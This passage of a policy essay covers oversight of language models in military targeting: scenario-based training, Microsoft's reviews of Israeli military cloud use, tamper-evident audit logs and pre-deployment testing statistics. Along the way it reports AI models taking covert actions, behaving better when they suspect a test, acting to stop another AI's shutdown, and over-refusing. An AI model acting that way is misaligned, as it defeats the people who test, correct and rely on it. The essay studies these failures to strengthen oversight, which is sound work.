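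OpenAI described a somewhat different method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. The model learns the text of the rules and practises reasoning through the relevant ones before it answers. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) gave early results on how well OpenAI's models followed the Spec, using test prompts written by models and human experts. These models followed it better than OpenAI's best model from the previous May.

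### Does the training carry over?

A developer cannot write a scenario for every situation in a war, so the habits it trains have to hold in situations the training did not include. The closest evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, in which Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, on a short text against covert actions, such as withholding relevant information or secretly doing worse work. In 26 evaluations unlike the training scenarios, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

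Those are large improvements on roughly the failure a commander has most reason to fear. But the trained models also remarked more often that they were probably in a test, and this awareness made them behave better, so some of the gain could disappear in real use. Chupilkin's models likewise became far less willing to start a war after reading one sentence about an alignment test.

Training can also carry over to behaviour it was not meant to change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20 per cent of selected questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the examples kept the same code but had the user ask for insecure code for a security class. In a milder case, Xue and colleagues' model refused maths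 problems after its safety training.

These results suggest that a model learns something about the reason for an answer as well as its content. Training a military model on thousands of answers about killing people without context could therefore change its behaviour on other tasks. Neither study used military material, but it would be sensible for each training example to state the lawful purpose and the people responsible.

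Rules about stopping may not generalize well either. Developers train their models to accept their own shutdown, but Fortune (2026) reports that when researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would shut down another AI model, all seven acted to protect it. In a targeting platform where several assistants pass work to each other, one might have to report that another is faulty, so the training should include that case. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examines more generally how framing, context and social signals affect whether agents comply, and all of those will be different in a headquarters.

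Training on a text therefore changes behaviour in situations the examples don't cover, often by a lot. The extent of the change is hard to predict, which is a good reason to make the examples resemble the real work.

### Scenarios the developer has to invent

A developer without deployment data has to guess the wording of the platform prompt, the layout of a target list, the abbreviations, the way the integrator splits a task, and the mistakes in the computer-vision labels. Some of this is in published doctrine, but people who may never have worked in a targeting cell have to make up the rest.

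Invented examples will tend to be too dramatic. If half the invented target lists contain a hidden school, the model will learn to expect one and will flag far too many lists. Most of the training examples should be ordinary lists with nothing wrong in them. Only the customer knows how many real lists are like that.

The Pentagon could supply unclassified scenarios without sharing real prompts. It already runs exercises against invented enemies, and Minab and the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade are publicly known. An officer could take the structure of a real mistake, change the place, dates, units and sensors, and fill in a form like this one.

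| Part of the form | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Where the model sits | An automated function ranks a list, and an officer reads the result an hour later |
| Documents | Three reports in the usual format, one of them six years old |
| The problem | The oldest report calls a building a barracks. The newest mentions a bus stop and children's paintings in the windows |
| Good answer | Leaves the building out of the ranking, gives both dates, and refers the question to the target intelligence officer |
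| Tempting bad answer | Ranks the building last and adds "low confidence" |
| Matched version | The newest report describes sentries and ammunition crates, and the model should rank the building normally |

The matched version teaches the model to respond to the evidence instead of the word "barracks". It also protects against over-refusal, since each pair includes one task the model should simply do.

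The number of scenarios need not be large. Five officers each writing four a day would produce 1,000 in ten weeks, and a language model could produce variants of each scenario. Xue and colleagues got more from a few hundred closely matched examples than from thousands of general ones. Their model was small and was learning a different task, but the result suggests that a few hundred realistic cases would be worth an officer's time.

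Changing the names in a scenario may not remove everything secret. The scenario may still reveal that two sensors can see through a certain kind of roof, or that staff routinely skip a certain check. A large collection may reveal more than any single scenario, so a security reviewer would have to read the whole set. Where the structure of the scenarios is itself secret, developer staff with security clearances could work on them inside a government building, although training a model there would be slower and more expensive.

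The customer also has an interest in the answers, and a department that once asked for "minimal refusal rates" might send only scenarios where the model should comply. The developer should therefore write its own cases for the limits and keep control of the text the grader compares answers against. For the customer's scenarios, three officers and a military lawyer could each write down the right response separately before discussing it. If they agree, the developer has a good training example. If experienced people who have the whole file disagree about whether the building should stay on the list, the model should learn to refer that decision.

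## Logs and tests: checking behaviour from outside

A developer that has trained a model on realistic scenarios still has to find out how it behaves once a military is using it. Microsoft faced a similar problem in 2025, when it tried to check, without reading the Israeli military's stored data, whether the military was breaking the terms of Microsoft's cloud and AI services. Its first review found no evidence of misuse, but a second review four months later led it to shut off some of the services.

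### Microsoft's two reviews

Press reports prompted both reviews. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) used internal company data to report that, by March 2024, the Israeli military's use of the two companies' AI had risen to nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and also heavily used transcription and translation tools.

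After employees raised concerns, Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. In May 2025 the company announced that, after interviewing dozens of employees and studying documents, it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms (Microsoft, 2025).

On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and a Hebrew-language outlet published a joint investigation. +972's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes how Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Azure. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in the company and Israeli intelligence. Three of the intelligence sources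 said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft replied that it had not known of any such surveillance. Nine days after publication, it opened the second review, run by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy.

The investigators reviewed Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not access the customer's files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), Microsoft's president told employees on 25 September that the company's records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some storage and AI subscriptions. It continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

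The shutdown probably did the unit little harm. According to Guardian reporting reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* (2025), the unit moved the data within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* reports military officials as saying that the unit had backed everything up in advance and lost nothing. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* closed the inquiry in June 2026 with the factual findings unchanged.

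### What usage records can prove

Billing and usage records are good evidence of how much of a service a customer used, when, and in which data centre. They can also contradict what the customer says. After the August article, an Israeli military spokesperson said that Microsoft had not worked with the military on storing or processing data, which seems inconsistent with what Microsoft later found in its records.

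Such records are much weaker evidence of purpose. The leaked documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. But the same space could instead hold nearly six million hours of drone video at two gigabytes an hour. The reporters also couldn't tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of Israeli army units buy cloud services from Microsoft. The 200-fold rise in AI use is also ambiguous, since the military could have been translating newspapers, intercepted calls or both.

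Usage records also can't show whether an answer was right. An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting mistakes based on bad machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. A wrong translation costs the customer the same as a correct one, so the two look the same on a bill.

The May result was also weak evidence of good conduct because Microsoft, as it acknowledged, cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on a government cloud supplied by other companies. Interviews with employees have limits too. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*, report that executives were concerned that staff in Israel might have concealed information during the first review. Microsoft has since promised to change how it oversees employees who hold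 security clearances from foreign governments, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. An employee with such a clearance may know what a customer is doing and be forbidden to tell the company. OpenAI's cleared engineers at the Pentagon could be in the same position.

The second review succeeded mainly because the investigators knew what to look for. The Guardian had named a unit, a type of data and a location, and Smith conceded that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Usage records are therefore more useful for checking a specific allegation than for discovering misuse.

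From these records, the developer of a language model in a targeting system could learn that use had doubled overnight, but not that the model had dropped the word "school" from a summary. The developer would also have less power to respond than Microsoft had. Under the policy in the White House memorandum of June 2026, a developer that discovered misuse could object or end the contract but could not simply switch the model off.

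### What an audit log should hold

Finding a dropped warning requires a record of the content, kept by someone allowed to hold it. A useful log entry for the earlier referral about people in the warehouse might look like this.

| Field | Invented entry | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 7.2, installed on 3 March | Which other strikes relied on the same version |
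| Platform prompt | Full text of template 14, last edited at 16:40 by a named sergeant | Whether an instruction told the model to leave something out |
| Inputs | Target folder; drone report from 19:00 | Whether the model had the evidence |
| Output | Full text of the message to the commander | Whether the evidence reached the person deciding |
| Flags | "People may be inside the building" | Whether the doubt was visible |
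| Approver | The commander, identified by login | Who made the decision |
| Time spent | Message open from 22:14 to 22:19; drone report opened at 22:15 | Whether the commander had a real chance to read it |
| Override | None; the commander moved the strike to another night | Whether somebody set a warning aside, and why |

The override field would have been useful after the strike on the school in Minab. The public knows only from anonymous sources that commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence. A log could have recorded who bypassed them, when, and what reason they gave.

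Every log entry also needs a case number that stays with the target from one function to the next. If a clinic is left out of a nomination because the platform split the work, an investigator can then put the exchanges in order and find where it was omitted.

A model doesn't change after delivery, so investigators can rerun the original request on the same version. Language models choose words partly at random, so one rerun may not reproduce the mistake. If the mistake was a missing warning, 100 reruns would show whether the model leaves it out once or 60 times. This requires the Pentagon to keep a copy of each model after replacing it. Asking the model why it left something out is a poor alternative, because it will produce a plausible explanation, true or not.

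The time field can be misleading, because an officer may leave a message open while taking a phone call, or approve it in ten seconds after discussing the target all afternoon. It is most informative at the extremes. If an officer approved 40 strikes in four minutes without opening any images, nobody can seriously claim that the officer checked them.

Storing the logs is unlikely to be a problem. If a platform handles 100,000 requests a day and logs 20 kilobytes of text for each, the log grows by two gigabytes a day, about as much as an hour of video. The platform can store long documents and images once and refer to them from each log entry that uses them.

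### How to detect a changed log

Someone who wants to hide a mistake may try to edit the log. A cryptographic digest makes such edits detectable. It is a short string of characters that a standard function, *H*, calculates from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same digest, but changing even one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that matches an existing digest.

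The platform links the entries by including each digest in the next calculation:

digest of entry 2 = H(text of entry 2 + digest of entry 1)

Suppose someone later changes "12 people" to "no people" in the first entry of the warehouse log. The digests below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original digest | Digest recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. At 22:00 the model reports 12 people in the warehouse | 7c1e | b90a |
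| 2. At 22:15 the commander opens the drone report | 4f82 | 13d7 |
| 3. At 22:19 the commander moves the strike | e05b | 9c64 |

If the editor changes only the first entry, its digest becomes b90a, but the second entry still contains 7c1e. A simple program will find the mismatch. A more careful editor would recalculate all the later digests, which would make the log consistent again but change the last digest from e05b to 9c64. An inspector who received e05b that night will know that someone has altered the log.

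The method therefore works only if the platform regularly sends its latest digest to somebody the editor does not control. This should be possible even on a secret network, because nobody can work backwards from a digest to the text. An outsider could still guess a short entry and check the guess against the digest, so the platform should add a random number to each entry before computing the digest.

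The developer could also receive these digests without learning any secrets. If the Pentagon later blamed the model for a bad strike, a cleared auditor could use them to confirm that the log had not been altered since.

Linked digests can prove that somebody changed the log, but recovering the original words requires a second copy. They also can't detect an entry that was false when someone wrote it, or a conversation that took place outside the system, such as two officers discussing the school by telephone.

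### Who could read it

The commander's staff could use the log first, for example to notice that a night shift overrides nearly every flag, but they have the least reason to look for their own mistakes. Military lawyers can compare approvals with the rules of engagement, although the lawyer who cleared a strike should not review it.

An inspector general works inside the department but outside the command that carried out the strike, and can take complaints from an analyst who has no lawful way to speak to the press. US law allows the Secretary of Defense to stop some of the inspector general's audits on national security grounds, but the Secretary must notify Congress. Members of the armed services and intelligence committees can demand records and change the law, but they have few staff with both the clearances and the technical knowledge to examine a log. Cleared outside auditors could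 supply that knowledge if someone hires them and gives them enough access to the records.

These readers need different material. A committee can learn a lot from the monthly number of overrides, but a lawyer investigating one strike needs the images and messages.

Pentagon policy already supports this approach. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, proposed that the Department of Defense's use of AI be "traceable". In its *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, the board asked that technical experts understand the department's AI systems, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". When the department adopted the principle in February 2020, it replaced "technical experts" with "relevant personnel", which could include the officers who use a system. It reaffirmed the principle in 2021.

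The principle fits commercial language models badly. The Pentagon does not have the full training data for Claude or ChatGPT, and the government calls such models black boxes. The principle's wording also does not require a record of each use that names the person who approved the result. A good log would make an individual decision traceable even if nobody could fully explain the model. But it is unclear how much weight the principle still has. Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 includes a section on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

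### Objections to keeping a log

A complete log would be valuable to an enemy because it would put targets, intelligence sources and the military's own doubts in one place. A spy with access could learn which sensors work and which kinds of evidence stop a strike. The risk is serious, although much of this material is already in target folders and message systems. The platform can reduce the added risk by keeping the most sensitive inputs in their original databases and storing only a reference and a digest in the log. It can also record who reads the log.

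Logging could also make officers worse at their jobs. An officer who fears that any override will look bad in an inquiry may drop legitimate targets whenever the model flags a possible problem. Another may avoid asking "could this be a school?" because the log would show that the officer had wondered. Staff might then move their difficult conversations to the telephone, where they would not be logged.

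Aviation has a similar problem with cockpit recordings. Investigators use them to find the cause of a crash, and many countries restrict their use for other purposes so that pilots will accept being recorded. The military could similarly let reviewers use the log to correct procedures, but allow its use against an individual only where there is evidence of a crime, a false entry or gross neglect. The platform should record what the model received and produced and what officers decided, but not what officers say to each other in the room. Officers would still be somewhat more guarded, and it is hard to know how much without trying the system in exercises.

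### Testing before deployment

A log is useful after the model has acted. To catch faults earlier, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before it goes into use, with security checks and prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests, according to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

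This arrangement is useful because the developer cannot choose easy questions and the Pentagon can include classified material that the developer will never see. The testers also sensibly compare the model's answers with human ones, since tired analysts leave out warnings too. But an analyst's mistake usually affects one folder, while a fault in a model can appear in every headquarters that uses it.

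The order doesn't include the number of prompts, the score a model needs to pass, or how often a model has failed. The number of prompts matters a lot for detecting rare faults.

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of dropping a warning in each trial. The chance that it drops none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this chance to 5 per cent:

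(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3 ÷ *n*, the model would get a perfect score less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call 3 ÷ *n* the 95 per cent upper bound.

| Trials with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100,000 similar requests |
|---|---|---|
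| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

A model that keeps the warning in 3,000 tests out of 3,000 could still drop the warning once in every 1,000 cases. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the tests can't establish that. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise that upper bound to about 1 in 630.

These trials must test the behaviour in question. If a test contains 3,000 ordinary requests and 15 of them include a warning that the model could drop, only those 15 count as trials. A model that drops nearly one warning in five could still get a perfect score.

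Test prompts also have to be independent. A tester might write 30 scenarios and use software to make 100 versions of each by changing names and dates. If the model handles every version of a scenario the same way, those 3,000 prompts provide little more information than 30, and the upper bound is about 10 per cent. Writing another 30 scenarios would add far more information than producing another 3,000 versions.

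Testers can also spoil the result after a failure. If they send the developer the prompts the model failed and then rerun the same test on the corrected model, a perfect score may mean only that the model has learned those prompts, so they need new scenarios for the second test.

In June the White House ordered defence and intelligence officials to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October. A separate plan for computing facilities is supposed to include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. It is unclear whether the methods or the range exist yet, and officials may keep some of the methods classified. The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". No test can prove that a language model never fails, so the methods will need to set a tolerable failure rate for each kind of task.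 That rate should be lower for omitting a clinic from a target folder than for misspelling a village's name in a logistics report.

### When the prompt changes after the test

The Pentagon approves a version of the model, but its staff use that version with a platform prompt added. If someone adds "keep summaries under 50 words" to a template, the model may start dropping dates and warnings to meet the limit. The test results would then no longer describe what officers receive, even though the approved model hasn't changed.

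A new model might arrive only a few times a year, but if staff edit each of a platform's 50 templates monthly, they create 600 new combinations of model and template a year. Nobody could repeat a full evaluation for each one, but the platform could automatically run a few hundred fixed cases whenever a template changes, and keep the old template in use until the new one passes. A perfect score on 300 independent cases would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That is too weak for final approval, but the tests would catch an edit that makes the model drop half its warnings.

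The White House memorandum may already provide a basis for requiring this. It says that no company should be able to "materially modify" a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. That wording could cover Palantir's edits to a prompt if they change the model's answers enough. It would not cover edits by military staff, which can do just as much damage.

### Models that recognise tests

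The 3 ÷ *n* calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, which is doubtful. Developers' 2026 system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) describe models that sometimes show signs of recognising an evaluation. Models in two of the experiments described earlier also behaved more cautiously when they suspected a test or were told of one. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its score is a poor guide to how it will behave in routine use in a targeting cell.

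The Pentagon may be better placed than the developer to deal with this. It can test with the real platform prompt, real abbreviations and documents as untidy as those its analysts receive. It can also run the same cases with and without a sentence telling the model that it is being tested. If the model keeps 99 per cent of the warnings with the sentence and 90 per cent without it, the better score can't be trusted. A small difference is less informative, because the model may have recognised the test both times.

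Testers can also give a new model copies of live requests while the old model keeps doing the work. Reviewers compare the two sets of answers, and nobody acts on the new ones. Because the requests are real, they contain no artificial clues that the model is being tested. Hiding invented targets among live ones would be more realistic, but a false target could end up on a strike list, so testers should do this only in exercises.

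After approval, staff could check a random sample of logged answers against the source documents each week. This is slow and takes analysts away from other tasks, but it measures how the model behaves with new templates, data and users, which a pre-deployment test can only predict.

### Reporting back without revealing secrets

If the Pentagon finds that a model drops warnings, the developer needs enough detail to correct the next version, but the prompts may be secret. Some ways of passing on the information already exist, and others appear to be only proposals.

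| Way of checking or reporting | Status |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model | Exists, by Anthropic's undisputed account |
| The Pentagon sends the developer feedback | Exists, though how detailed it is has not been made public |
| Cleared developer staff work with users | OpenAI's agreement provides for it; their access is unclear |
| Standard test methods and a national security test range | The White House has ordered the methods and planned the range |
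| The customer runs a test suite the developer wrote and returns the scores | Apparently only a proposal |
| The customer sends regular totals of refusals, flags and overrides | Apparently only a proposal |
| Independent cleared evaluators examine the model and its logs | Apparently only a proposal |

**Test suites that the customer runs.** The developer could write 300 invented target folders that contain a warning and 300 matching ones that don't. The Pentagon would run all 600 on its own network, with its own prompts, and return only the number of warnings the model kept and the number of false ones it added. The developer would run the same suite on its own copy of the model. If the model dropped two warnings in the developer's run and 12 in the Pentagon's, the difference would probably not be due to chance, and the developer would have good reason to suspect the platform prompt.

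This is the easiest of the proposals to accept, because those numbers contain no information about real operations. But the developer has to invent the folders, and may miss the faults that matter in real ones. The Pentagon should therefore add its own cases and withhold some from the developer, so that nobody can train the next model to pass them.

Every month or quarter, the Pentagon could tell the developer what share of requests each model version refused and how many of its flags proved correct. If refusals rose from 0.4 to 1.9 per cent after an update, the developer would know, without reading any prompts, that something had gone wrong. Claude Gov already produces risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and OpenAI's classifiers could supply similar totals.

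Even counts can reveal sensitive information. Associated Press reporters learned of a 200-fold rise in a military's AI use from totals alone. A sudden increase in target nominations could warn an enemy of an attack, so the Pentagon should send percentages, combine figures from many units and delay the report until the figures are no longer sensitive. A three-month delay would be tolerable for training a new model, but far too long for a fault that is affecting strikes now. For urgent faults, the Pentagon would have to describe the problem to cleared developer staff.

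Counts can also be misleading. The number of refusals may fall because the model has improved, or because analysts have learned which words to avoid. A count of flags leaves out the warnings the model should have raised but didn't. Somebody has to read a sample of the log to estimate how many there were.

Outside evaluators with security clearances, who work for neither the developer nor the military, could read that sample, test the model on the real platform and publish a short unclassified report. The cloud providers that already test Claude are also third parties, but they earn money from hosting models for the Pentagon. An independent evaluator that did not depend on the Pentagon for its next contract would have less reason to pass a poor model.

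Microsoft's second review shows how restrictions can limit outside reviewers. Microsoft hired Covington, an outside firm, but had its own lawyers direct the investigation. Nobody on the team could open the customer's files. In May 2026, EFF, a digital rights organisation, and four other groups were still asking Microsoft to publish the findings. That month, *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over spy probe* (Arab News, 2026) reported that the general manager of Microsoft Israel would leave after the inquiry. The summary Microsoft published in June confirmed that the unit had used storage and AI services but did not describe what the unit had done with them.

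An evaluator for a targeting system would need stronger terms. It should choose which log entries to read, because a customer that picks the sample can leave out the nights when the system performed badly. The Pentagon should be able to remove secrets from the public report, but not a finding that the model drops warnings. Congress could receive the full version and pay for the work, so that neither the developer nor the command under review controls the evaluator's income. Few people have both the necessary clearances and knowledge of language models and targeting, and most of them have probably worked for a developer or the military. The evaluator should disclose those ties and not let people review their former employers.
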